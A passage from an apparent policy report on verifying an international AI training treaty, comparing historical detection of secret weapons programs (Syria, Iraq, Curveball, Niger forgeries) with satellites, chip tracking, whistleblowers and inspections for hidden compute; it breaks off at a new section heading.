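Syria hid a reactor in a plain, boxy building in the desert near al-Kibar. The building lacked a cooling tower and power lines, the usual signs of a reactor. American satellites had monitored the site since 2001, but the Bush administration doubted that it was nuclear until it saw pictures from inside the building. They showed a reactor core like the one at Yongbyon in North Korea and, reportedly, North Koreans at the site. According to press reports, Israeli agents had copied the pictures from a Syrian official's computer. *Der Spiegel* placed the theft in a London hotel in 2006, and *The New Yorker* placed it in the official's home in Vienna in 2007.

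Satellites therefore located the building, but most of the proof came from theft. Nobody inside the program is known to have revealed it voluntarily. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007, and the CIA presented its evidence publicly in April 2008. American officials had high confidence that North Korea had helped, but low confidence that the reactor was for weapons, because they had found no plant to separate plutonium from its fuel.

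Syria cleared the site before inspectors arrived. The IAEA took until 2011 to conclude that the building was very likely a reactor. Its director general, Yukiya Amano, said it was deeply regrettable that Israel had destroyed the building before the agency could do its job, though Syria might never have let inspectors in.

### Evidence that other governments cannot check

Intelligence services rarely publish their sources, because a source the target knows about soon stops working. Other governments have to take the conclusion on trust. After the Syrian strike, the IAEA complained that the United States and Israel had not told it of their suspicions in time. When its board sent the case to the Security Council in 2011, some members abstained and questioned the agency's reliance on other countries' intelligence. Governments that accept such evidence can also be badly misled, as many were about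 Iraq in 2003. Governments may even destroy evidence to protect sources. Swiss authorities arrested the CIA's agents in the Khan network for illegal exports, and the Swiss government then destroyed their files, over the objections of some European officials.

Few countries have services that can do this work. During talks on a nuclear test ban in the 1990s, China, India and Pakistan argued that the superpowers would use their superior monitoring to disadvantage everyone else. Rolf Ekeus tried to stop governments from using UNSCOM's inspections as cover for spying. Hans Blix, who led a later UN inspection body in Iraq in 2002 and 2003, suspected that some Iraqis resisted his inspections because they thought inspectors with links to intelligence services might help pick bombing targets.

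Intelligence services have also missed a lot. In 1974 American analysts thought drilling at India's test site was a search for water or oil. In 1998 India hid its preparations by working at night and when satellites were not overhead, and returning vehicles to the same parking places before morning. The CIA could not recruit anyone who knew about the tests. South Africa's six bombs surprised Washington, even though both superpowers had photographed its test site.

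Some intelligence failures came from looking for the wrong thing. Before China's first nuclear test, in 1964, American services searched for reactors that could make plutonium, according to a review of Jeffrey Richelson's history *Spying on the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. They found none and concluded that no Chinese bomb was imminent, but China had used uranium. Analysts made the same kind of mistake about Iraq's magnetic separators, and more photographs would not have helped much in either case.

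### Iran after the bombing

Governments that act on intelligence may use force, as Israel did in 1981 when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Hansen writes that the bombing delayed the Iraqi program for a few years but drove it underground, and that by 1990 it was more advanced than most outsiders knew.

Iran is now the clearest example of how bombing can disrupt inspections. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning, and the United States joined nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, including Natanz and Fordow. More strikes followed in a second war that began on 28 February 2026.

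Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. Last quarter they inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's last figure before the bombing was about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent uranium-235. That stock contains 264 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, by the agency's rule of thumb of 25 kilograms per bomb. The agency also doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to a confidential report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Satellites can photograph trucks at a tunnel entrance, but they can't detect a few dozen steel canisters inside.

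In October the IAEA's chief, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The United States has meanwhile turned to insiders, offering up to $20 million and "possible relocation" in November for information about the program's sites, equipment and staff. Iran's foreign minister called the offer repugnant and asked the IAEA and the Security Council to condemn it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Slams US’s ‘Repugnant’ $20Mn Reward for Nuclear Info* (2026). *‘Recruiting accomplices for crime’* (2026), from Iran's state-run Press TV, described the offer as a way to recruit informants for attacks on scientists and nuclear sites. After two rounds of bombing, many Iranians who want their government to keep its promises may see the offer the same way.

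### Seeing a data center from outside

A large data center is easier to find than a bomb workshop. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably identify sites of about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, by their cooling equipment. A site of that size would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but need a row of large cooling towers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have even one cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same chillers as a supermarket or hospital, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

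The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin. It comes from one researcher's image classifier, which recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence services may do better, but the sample included no sites that anyone was trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that a determined state might conceal a data center with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

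In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues give a similar estimate. They rate satellites and aircraft as very useful for checking another country for sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, somewhat useful for sites of 1,000, and no use for sites of 100. Whether that is good enough depends on the limit in the agreement. The table combines their ratings with the time a site of each size would need to reach three possible limits, again assuming 40 percent efficiency.

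| H100-equivalents | Satellites and aircraft | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very useful | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | Very useful | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Somewhat useful | 29 days | 290 days | 80 years |
| 100 | No use | 290 days | 8 years | 800 years |

Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten survey would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Satellites could do much of the monitoring for such a limit, because a site small enough to avoid detection would need years to exceed it. MIRI proposes banning runs above 10^24 FLOP, which a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could exceed in a month. If governments lower the limit as training becomes more efficient, satellites will become less useful.

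Satellites are also better at finding data centers than at identifying their purpose. Scher and Thiergart think images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data center from other kinds, though heat sensors might help identify a building as a data center, because its temperature stays steady day and night. Baker and colleagues suggest using images to choose which suspect sites to inspect.

The best time to look for a hidden data center is probably during construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could put enough chips under the sea for a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, though only in demanding conditions. Satellites could probably follow the construction, but finding the finished site would be much harder and might require underwater microphones. A data center in a disused mine would be easier to maintain, and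 its owner could disguise the digging as ordinary mining.

Chip sales records could also help investigators find hidden training. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips made worldwide to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If each of those chips performs as well as an H100, that is more than three times the number needed for a training run of 10^27 operations in just over three months. An owner would still have to gather the chips in one place or make them work together at a distance.

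Scattered chips are the hardest case for satellites. MIRI's original draft allowed clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents to go unregistered, and a state might link thousands of them over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) says the draft did not deal with this well enough. It proposes counting a cluster's memory as well as its speed, which would nearly double the cost of cheating and require five times as many sites, though satellites could not recognize any of them. MIRI relies instead on chip tracking, site inspections and the chance that some of the technicians who would have to visit tens of thousands of locations would talk.

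This is one reason Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as very useful for checking another country at every cluster size from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 16. They rate ordinary human intelligence and interviews only "somewhat useful." These ratings are judgments, not test results, and the whistleblower rating for 16 chips looks optimistic, since a handful of people could run such a cluster.

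### Spying as a deterrent

To catch a forbidden training run inside a registered data center, an intelligence service would need an agent on the staff or a way into the computers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on this kind of access.

A state that fears a rival's AI project has reason to stop it, because the rival might use the result to dominate others or might lose control of it. AI projects are also easy to damage. An intelligence service could corrupt a training run through a cyberattack, and as a last resort a state could bomb the data center. If every government knows this, none will expect a dash for dominance to succeed. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction,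 and presents it as a description of a situation that may soon exist, not a recommendation to attack. The scheme needs no inspectors or treaty, but it starts with espionage, because a state can only threaten projects it knows about.

This approach depends on intelligence services being right and finding out early enough to act. Each government would decide for itself, from evidence that others can't see, whether a rival had gone too far. In the Cold War each side could count the other's missile silos from space, but the difference between an acceptable training run and an alarming one lies in software and may be a matter of opinion.

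MIRI's draft treaty would cover some of this. Parties could pass intelligence to a confidential office, and would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote sensors. The draft also lets a state with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project sabotage, seize or bomb it as a last resort. That state would have to announce what it was targeting and why, but not its evidence. The treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would review the action.

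Under either plan, a country that detects spying may mistake it for preparation to attack. A list of a rival's data centers is also a list of targets. Hacking is more alarming, because an intruder who can read the records of a training run may also be able to ruin it, and the engineers who discover the intrusion can't know whether the intruder meant only to read them. Photographing a missile silo carried much less of this risk. Scher and colleagues suggest an early stage in which the United States and China would confidentially tell each other where their data centers are and how large they are. Watching the declared sites would then be less alarming, but intelligence services would still have to search for undeclared ones in secret.

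## Which channel came first, and how late

The table compares eleven secret programs by the same rules, which is a fairer test than relying on one example, because each channel has a case that favors it. The Soviet germ program favors insiders, Iraq favors inspectors, and the Krasnoyarsk radar favors satellites. The delays to first suspicion and to proof are both counted from the start of the secret work, even if the state had not yet accepted the rule against it. Proof means evidence that would satisfy a skeptical third government. "Source unclear" means that the public record doesn't settle whether an intelligence service's first lead came from a sensor or a person.

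| Program | Work began | First suspicion | Proof | Years to suspicion | Years to proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament | about 1921 | about 1922, paid informants | 1926, dock workers | 1 | 5 |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | 1979, émigrés | 1992, official admission | 6 | 19 |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | about 1981 | 1983, satellite | 1983, satellite | 2 | 2 |
| Taiwan's plutonium plant | about 1987 | 1988, CIA agent inside | 1988, the same agent | 1 | 1 |
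| Iraq, nuclear | 1981 | by 1981, source unclear | 1991, inspectors | 0 | 10 |
| Iraq, biological | 1986 | by 1991, source unclear | 1995, inspectors | 5 | 9 |
| North Korea, plutonium | 1989 | 1989, satellite | 1992, inspectors | 0 | 3 |
| Iran, enrichment | 1985 | 1995, source unclear | 2003, inspectors | 10 | 18 |
| Libya, nuclear | 1995 | 2000, CIA agent among the suppliers | 2003, seized cargo | 5 | 8 |
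| Syrian reactor | 2001 | 2001, satellite | 2007, stolen photographs | 0 | 6 |
| 9M729 missile | about 2008 | by 2014, source unclear | 2018, source unclear | 6 | 10 |

Most rows involve a judgment call:

- Germany's two early dates are approximate. Allied inspectors were buying tips, so they probably suspected hidden arms soon after the army began hiding them.
- The table dates Soviet proof to Yeltsin's admission, not to Pasechnik's defection in 1989, which produced only testimony.
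- The start date for Krasnoyarsk is an assumption. The radar was already very large in the 1983 photographs, so the table allows two years of building. It dates proof to the photographs, not to Moscow's admission in 1989.
- Taiwan's row covers only the work that Chang Hsien-yi reported, not the earlier effort that Washington had opposed in the 1970s. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Building Nuclear Weapons* notes that the plant had a civilian cover story and that the IAEA was inspecting Taiwan's research reactor at the time.
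- The National Academies date suspicion of Iraq's nuclear ambitions to the late 1970s, before the secret enrichment began. But Western governments didn't learn the main method until 1991, so a lag of zero is generous to them.
- For Iraq's biological program, 1991 is the latest possible date, since the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up such weapons that April.
- North Korea's clock starts with the first separation that it failed to declare. American and South Korean newspapers were already reporting on the suspected separation plant that summer.
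- Iran later told inspectors that its centrifuge work began in 1985. Counting from the construction at Natanz, which American intelligence was watching by 2001, would cut the time to proof to two years.
- The date for Libya is when the CIA reportedly recruited its Swiss agent, who may have reported on Libya only later.
- American officials doubted that the Syrian building was nuclear until they saw the stolen pictures, so crediting satellites is generous.
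- NATO governments endorsed the American case on the 9M729 in 2018, but Washington never published its evidence. A strict judge would leave the proof entry blank.

### Who came first

If we credit whoever collected the information, intelligence services came first in nine of the eleven cases. The exceptions are Germany, where inspectors paid for tips, and the Soviet Union, where émigrés passed on what residents of Sverdlovsk had told them. Inspectors never raised the first suspicion through their own measurements.

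However, the two CIA agents, Chang and the Swiss businessman, were also insiders. Counting them as insiders raises that group's total from one case to three and leaves the intelligence services with seven. In four of those seven, the source is unclear. If an insider gave the first lead in all four, insiders would account for seven of the eleven cases. Based on the public record, the insiders' total is therefore somewhere from three to seven.

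The record is clearer on which channel supplied proof. Inspectors did so in four cases, more than any other source. Satellites did so in one case, and insiders in one (the German dock workers) or two with Chang. The insiders' total would rise to four, equal to the inspectors', if Pasechnik's testimony also counted as proof and the evidence on the 9M729 came from a person. Insiders also helped others prove violations, as the Iraqi engineer did by explaining the separators. But all four of the inspectors' successes came in countries that had let them in, and Iraq did so only after losing a war.

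### Eight years against three months

The median time from the start of the work to first suspicion is two years. That figure is uncertain because the middle case is Krasnoyarsk, whose start date is a guess. The median would be five years if the time for Iraq and Syria were measured to when outsiders first had evidence about the actual plant.

The median time to proof is eight years. It falls to five if the count for Iran starts at Natanz and the count for Iraq's biological program starts at the 1991 order. It rises to ten if the count for Taiwan starts in 1970, when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and if proof is dated to Moscow's admission for Krasnoyarsk and to the IAEA's 2011 finding for Syria.

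By the earlier estimate, 300,000 H100s would finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in a little over three months. They could finish about thirty such runs in eight years, and about seven in two years.

Late proof of a nuclear weapons program was often good enough because bombs take so long to make. In Taiwan, Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria, proof came before the state had a weapon. A hidden training run leaves far less time, and it produces a file that the owner can copy and move in hours.

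The fairer comparison includes preparation, since a state must obtain chips, power and a building before it can train anything. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a crash national project with 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants above 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build, though government backing might shorten that a lot. Other governments would probably suspect a project of that size before training began.

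A smaller project, or one that began before the agreement, would give much less warning. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. The group thinks a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. That would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20 million or so advanced chips made so far. If each performed like an H100, 280,000 chips could finish a training run of 10^27 operations in about three and a half months. The estimate is a guess based on a model, and it covers only unambiguous evidence, so Washington might still be suspicious.

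### What other counts have found

Scholars have mostly counted something else: how accurate intelligence estimates were, rather than who found the program. Their results look contradictory at first.

*Misunderestimation* (2006), the conference version of an article Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published in 2014, compares American estimates of nuclear programs with what each country had achieved. It covers 16 of the 25 states that may have tried to develop nuclear weapons. Montgomery and Mount found that the United States overestimated programs much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, puts the number overestimated at nine of the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery and Mount mainly blamed policy, because analysts' conclusions tended to follow their government's attitude to the country.

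Montgomery's example was North Korea. American warnings about its uranium enrichment grew more ominous as relations worsened after 2000, and he thought them dubious. In November 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. Policy may well have influenced the American estimates, but the program existed, and scholars have as much trouble as intelligence agencies in judging the size of a secret program from outside.

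In a 2018 article for Good Authority, a political science site, Alex Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite result. He compared American, British, and West and East German estimates from the Cold War. American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European services got half of theirs wrong. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

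*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) examines close to 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Close to 80 percent of those Miller could test were correct. Accuracy was poor in the late 1950s and high in the 1960s, and he attributes the improvement to learning from early mistakes.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the scholars counted. Montgomery and Mount gave each country one verdict and included only states that had tried to get a bomb. Many of those states gave up or failed, so any forecast that they would succeed became an overestimate. Bollfrass and Miller counted individual assessments, so an intelligence service can score well by correctly repeating that a country isn't building a bomb.

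Contrary to the usual arguments about verification, Bollfrass found that larger and more complex programs led to worse intelligence estimates. So did programs that relied heavily on imports, although supply chains ought to be easier to follow. Melman had expected size to make secrets leak. Both could be right, since analysts may find it easier to learn that a big program exists than to judge how far along it is. Bollfrass also found that stricter IAEA inspections were associated with better intelligence, even where inspectors checked only declared sites.

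The National Academies' review comes closest to addressing when outsiders first knew. It concludes that in every known case American intelligence learned of a nuclear weapons effort relatively early, well before there was a bomb. By 1948, a year before the first Soviet test, analysts had identified the plants that made the material for the bomb. They identified China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before the first Chinese test. But they expected both tests to come later than they did. The review's standard is easier to meet than the table's. Iraq counts as an early detection because it had no bomb in 1991, although Western governments had missed its main enrichment method for a decade.

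The newest dataset, the treaty database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues analyzed, lists what inspectors were allowed to do but not what they found, so it can't be used to check the eleven cases.

### What the record leaves out

All of these counts leave out programs that nobody discovered. If five more programs had stayed secret, their time to proof would be unlimited, and the median for all sixteen would rise from eight years to ten. If eleven more had stayed secret, half of all violations would never have been proved.

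There is some reason to think the missing group exists. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) used the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries to argue that nearly any state could now build a basic enrichment centrifuge without foreign help. He also thinks a secret program would be "enormously difficult" to detect.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives reasons to expect few such secrets. A bomb can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, and a new leader may reveal what the last one hid, as Yeltsin did. Of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. The point about deterrence is much weaker for AI, because a state could use a secret model for research or cyberattacks for years and gain nothing by announcing it.

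Nuclear tests are a rare exception to the problem of missing cases. The international monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's known tests, and North Korea announced them itself, so the list of tests doesn't depend on what the network detected. There is no such independent list of secret factories and laboratories.

The table also probably undercounts insiders, because governments may hide their sources. The National Academies suggest that a government could protect a sensitive source by using commercial satellite pictures to justify an inspection. The public would then think the pictures came first, even if an insider had reported the program earlier.

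Memoirs bias the record the other way, toward human sources, because Alibek and Chang published their own accounts and satellites have no equivalent. The dating rule also favors human sources, since it dates suspicion by when analysts understood the evidence. If the table used the date of collection instead, it would credit satellites for Sverdlovsk.

Intelligence services also find more where they look harder. Hansen writes that American analysts seem to have known almost as much about Pakistan's nuclear program as Pakistani scientists did, while India, which Washington watched less critically, surprised them twice. Taiwan is the only state in the table that a friendly government caught, and friendly states may have hidden more than the record suggests.

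The choice of cases is also biased toward famous ones. The National Academies say that American officials learned early of nuclear weapons plans in Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland, all of which later gave them up. Adding those cases would shorten the time to suspicion and improve the intelligence services' score.

These objections don't change the finding that proof was slow. The median would fall below one year only if the table gained at least a dozen more programs, each proved within a year, and none that stayed hidden. New technology could change the pace. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates a race between tools for hiding nuclear work and tools for finding it. In the simulation, detection becomes less certain the faster AI improves the hiding tools, but this result rests on assumed growth rates, not past cases.

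The inspectors' record is also reliable, because they report their findings to governments and seldom have a source to hide. They are good at proving a violation once somebody has told them where to look. The ranking of insiders against satellites and intercepts as sources of first suspicion is unreliable, because it depends on four cases in which the source is still unclear.

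## Whether an insider's report can be believed

All eleven programs in the table were real, so the table can't show how often people report programs that don't exist. In the best-known false report, one man invented an account of biological weapons that became part of the American argument for invading Iraq in 2003. Around the same time, people with real knowledge said correctly that Iraq had given up its weapons programs, and the CIA did not believe them.

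### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi, arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that he was a chemical engineer and that Iraq was making germ agents in mobile laboratories. The BND passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which gave him the code name Curveball in its reports. By September 2001 it had sent nearly 100 of them to other American agencies. The Germans refused to let the Americans question him, saying he would not talk to Americans.

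President George W. Bush later appointed the WMD Commission to find out why American intelligence on Iraq had been so wrong. Its 2005 report traces how Curveball's story became an official judgment. In the late 1990s, American agencies thought Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002 they stated with "high confidence" that it did, largely because of Curveball. They attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources, but the three sources other than Curveball had each supplied a single report.

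The warnings began early:

- **May 2000.** The only American official to meet him before the war noticed that he spoke excellent English, although the BND had said he spoke none, and that he seemed to have a hangover.
- **Early 2001.** The BND described him as "out of control" and could not find him.
- **2001.** Two foreign services noted that satellite pictures showed a wall across the path his trucks supposedly used. CIA analysts guessed that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites.
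- **April 2002.** Another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, though it still believed much of his account.
- **Autumn 2002.** A German official in Washington privately called him a possible fabricator, according to Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division. Prados (2007), in *The Record on Curveball*, adds that the official later denied using that word.

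In December 2002 an officer from Drumheller's division told a CIA meeting that nobody had vetted Curveball, that his story had improved over time, and that he had become less helpful once Germany gave him residence. A weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed and technically accurate, and that another source supported it. The analyst won the argument, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented Curveball's account to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. Drumheller says he warned CIA director George Tenet by telephone the night before, which Tenet denies.

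After the invasion, investigators interviewed Curveball's former supervisors. They said his office had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed it had started the secret program. He had described an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed he was abroad at the time. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports that May. He was never an insider by this report's definition, since there was no program for him to know about.

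In 2011 the defector told the *Guardian* that he had made up his story. "I had the chance to fabricate something to topple [Saddam Hussein's] regime," he said, according to RFE/RL. In BBC interviews described in The World's *Informant who lied about WMDs goes public* (2013), he admitted that he had not been an eyewitness and had invented drawings and models of the laboratories. He also said that the BND kept taking him seriously even after his former boss contradicted him and he withdrew the story (DefenceTalk's *Defector admits fabricating crucial Iraq WMD intel report*).

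The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* reports that five senior BND officials blamed the Americans, saying Curveball had never claimed to make germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. This is hard to reconcile with his story about the accident, which he said happened during a production run. The BND never gave the CIA transcripts of its interviews, so the Americans could not check what he had originally said.

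### Why people believe false reports and dismiss true ones

The CIA suspected that Curveball lied to get permanent asylum, but he says his motive was political. The timing of his cooperation supports the CIA's suspicion, and his own explanation makes him look better, though he may have had both motives. Rewards can also attract false reports.

The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam, had clearer political motives. Two of its sources contributed to the October 2002 estimate, and both were fabricators. One described a possible new nuclear site, and the CIA concluded that the group had directed him. The other described mobile laboratories. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that he was lying, but it never withdrew his report, which was used in both the estimate and Powell's speech. The WMD Commission judged that the group's sources made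 little difference to the overall assessments, and it found no evidence that the group had coached Curveball.

Meanwhile, the CIA was sending relatives of Iraqi weapons scientists to ask them about their work. Risen (2004) reported in *C.I.A. Held Back Iraqi Arms Data, U.S. Officials Say* that the scientists told their relatives the programs had ended, and that the agency did not pass this on to the president. A CIA spokesman replied that the relatives had supplied nothing definitive or useful. About 30 people made such trips, according to *Risen*, a New York Sun article on the book in which the reporter described the effort. One of them, Dr. Alhaddad, flew to Baghdad in September 2002, and her brother told her there was no nuclear program. A CIA officer later told her husband that the agency thought her brother was lying.

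The CIA had some reason to doubt the reports. A scientist in a police state might lie even to his sister, and thirty matching answers mean much less if the government has told everyone what to say. A scientist may also know nothing about work done elsewhere. And a denial is harder to check than an accusation, because it gives inspectors no particular place to visit. Even so, the reports deserved some weight, especially as they agreed with what Hussein Kamel had told UN inspectors in 1995.

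Most experts had already decided that Iraq had secret weapons programs. An account posted by Brookings (2016) describes a meeting before the 2003 war at which someone asked whether anyone doubted that Iraq was running a secret centrifuge plant, and nobody did. Analysts had badly underestimated Iraq's programs before the 1991 war and did not want to repeat the mistake. They also treated missing evidence as a sign of deception. A CIA memo argued that years of fruitless UN searches showed the mobile laboratories were "well hidden", when those failures should have made the analysts less confident that the laboratories existed.

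Curveball's bad report also affected judgments about other weapons. A CIA analyst told the WMD Commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons came from confidence about biological ones. But Curveball probably did not cause the war. Hansen thinks even an accurate estimate would not have changed policymakers' minds.

### How to test a report

Agreement between sources is useful only if the sources are independent. Suppose one tip in ten is true, and that a true tip passes a given check nine times in ten while a false one passes three times in ten. A tip that passes one check has a 25 percent chance of being true, which rises to 50 percent after a second independent check and 75 percent after a third. But if the second and third sources only repeat the first, the chance stays at 25 percent. At a meeting in 2001, several intelligence services judged Curveball's core account reliable,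 but they were all assessing the same man's story.

Details make an insider's report more believable if only a participant could know them. American contractors tested Curveball's design and found that it worked, but this only showed that someone could have built it. Drumheller's colleague pointed out that other confirmed details proved Curveball had been to a site, but not that he knew of any weapons work there. Some of those details were also available in published sources.

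Physical checks can take little effort. A photograph of the wall contradicted Curveball's story in 2001, two years before the war, and analysts needed only to take it seriously. They failed to catch him partly because no office took full responsibility for checking him. The Defense Intelligence Agency's human intelligence service considered itself a "conduit" and left vetting to the analysts, who judged mainly whether the story was technically plausible. Drumheller did not worry much at first because he assumed the CIA had other sources. An inspectorate should therefore make one office responsible for checking each source, and record every conclusion that relies on that source so that it can correct them all if the source proves false.

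Lie detectors are a poor substitute for these checks. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that scientists have not established polygraphs as reliable for screening. He still recommends research into better lie detectors and thinks that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues advise against such research because governments could abuse the technology.

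Inspection is the strongest test, but states are reluctant to ask for it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but Scher reports that by 2026 no member had requested one. A request amounts to a public accusation and may fail embarrassingly. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by giving inspectors a yearly quota of short-notice visits that need no stated reason. They could then use a visit to follow up a tip without accusing anyone or revealing that a tip existed.

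### What a useful tip would contain

A tip that a state is "secretly training a large model" gives inspectors almost nothing to test. The table lists more useful details, how to check each one, and how to hide that it came from an insider.

| Detail in the tip | How to check it | How to protect the source |
|---|---|---|
| Location and layout of the site | Compare satellite pictures from before, during and after construction | Photograph the whole region |
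| Number and type of chips | Compare with sales, customs and chip-tracking records | Audit several buyers at once |
| Power supply | Check the substation, cooling equipment and grid records | Request records for all large users |
| Dates of the run | Look for steady heat and power use, or for unexplained chip-hours at a declared site | Request logs for a much longer period |
| Names and jobs of staff | Check publications, social media and job changes | Interview a larger group about routine matters |
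| Code or logs | Rerun a short portion on a trusted cluster | Never show the accused state the file |

Investigators can also check a report's details against each other. Suppose an engineer reports that 20,000 H100s trained a model for 60 days at a particular site. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, the run would have used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the site would have needed roughly 28 megawatts. If the site's only power line can carry 5 megawatts, the report is wrong, because the chips alone would draw 14. But one mistake doesn't prove that a source is lying, since an honest engineer may misjudge the number of chips in a building she has only partly seen.

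The details that best prove a report genuine are also the most dangerous to the source. If only six people knew the date a training run restarted after a failure, an inspector who asks about that date narrows the search for the informant to those six. Inspectors should use such details privately to judge the source, and base their questions to the government on facts that many people know.

Code and logs pose a further problem, because a leaked model could be dangerous or valuable. Baker and colleagues suggest that protected whistleblowing should cover descriptions of a violation and information to help investigators, but not the transfer of models, data or code outside secure systems. Under that rule, a tip would usually give inspectors a lead, and they would have to collect the proof themselves. Employees could also check their employer's declarations on a supervised computer and point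 out anything that doesn't match their own work, which could expose a false declaration even if they didn't know about the forbidden run.

### Forgeries and planted accusations

In 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports on an alleged deal for Iraq to buy 500 tons of uranium from Niger. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome what appeared to be the documents behind the deal. The State Department's analysts soon doubted them, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. When the IAEA received copies in early 2003, it immediately recognized them as forgeries. The signatures were fake, officials had the wrong titles, and one document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA then withdrew the three reports because they relied on the same forgeries.

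A forger could ask an AI model to correct the dates, titles and legal references in a fake document, and to produce matching emails, photographs and training logs. Inspectors should therefore give little weight to a document just because it looks right and has no mistakes. Physical evidence for a claim, such as chip serial numbers that match a manufacturer's records, is harder to fake. A series of copies of a model saved during training is also hard to fake if inspectors can rerun the training from one copy to the next and get the same result, though a skilled forger might still pass this test. Even genuine files may not show who ran the training or where.

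A rival state might plant a false tip to get its inspectors into a competitor's data center or to delay the competitor's work. Shutting down 100,000 H100s would cost $4.8 million a day at the rental price Baker and colleagues assume, $2 an hour for each chip. The accused company would also lose time against its competitors, which could matter more. The inspectorate should therefore apply the same checks to information from governments as to tips from individuals, and ask whether a government's evidence comes from a source it has already heard from.

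### Responding to ambiguous evidence

Many tips will remain neither proved nor disproved. Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly forceful responses:

1. **Requests for clarification.** The inspectorate asks the state to explain. Arms-control agreements have used standing commissions of experts to settle such questions.
2. **Focused investigation.** Inspectors check the suspected company, site or staff more intensively, for example by sampling more of its chips and computing jobs. The IAEA does something similar when it has a nuclear plant measure its entire stock again.
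3. **More intrusive verification.** Compliance tests normally reveal only whether a state passed. They could now reveal more, and inspectors might eventually read the code themselves.
4. **A precautionary pause.** In extreme cases, the inspectorate demands that the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters while the investigation continues.

They also suggest partial penalties, so that a state can't get away with a large violation by splitting it into several ambiguous ones.

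This order works well for a strange reading on a power meter, but it could endanger an insider. A request for clarification warns the government that someone may have talked and gives it time to clear the site, as Iraq did in 1991 while guards kept inspectors outside. After a tip from a person, inspectors should do their discreet checks first and ask for an explanation later.

Speed matters too, since a large run may take only three months. A pause could stop a forbidden run in a declared data center while inspectors investigate, but it would not affect an undeclared one, which inspectors would still have to find.

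## Whether a hidden training run would have enough insiders

An inspectorate's skill at checking tips helps only if someone sends one. Whether anyone does depends on how many people know about a hidden training run, how long they know about it, and how likely each of them is to talk.

### Who would know

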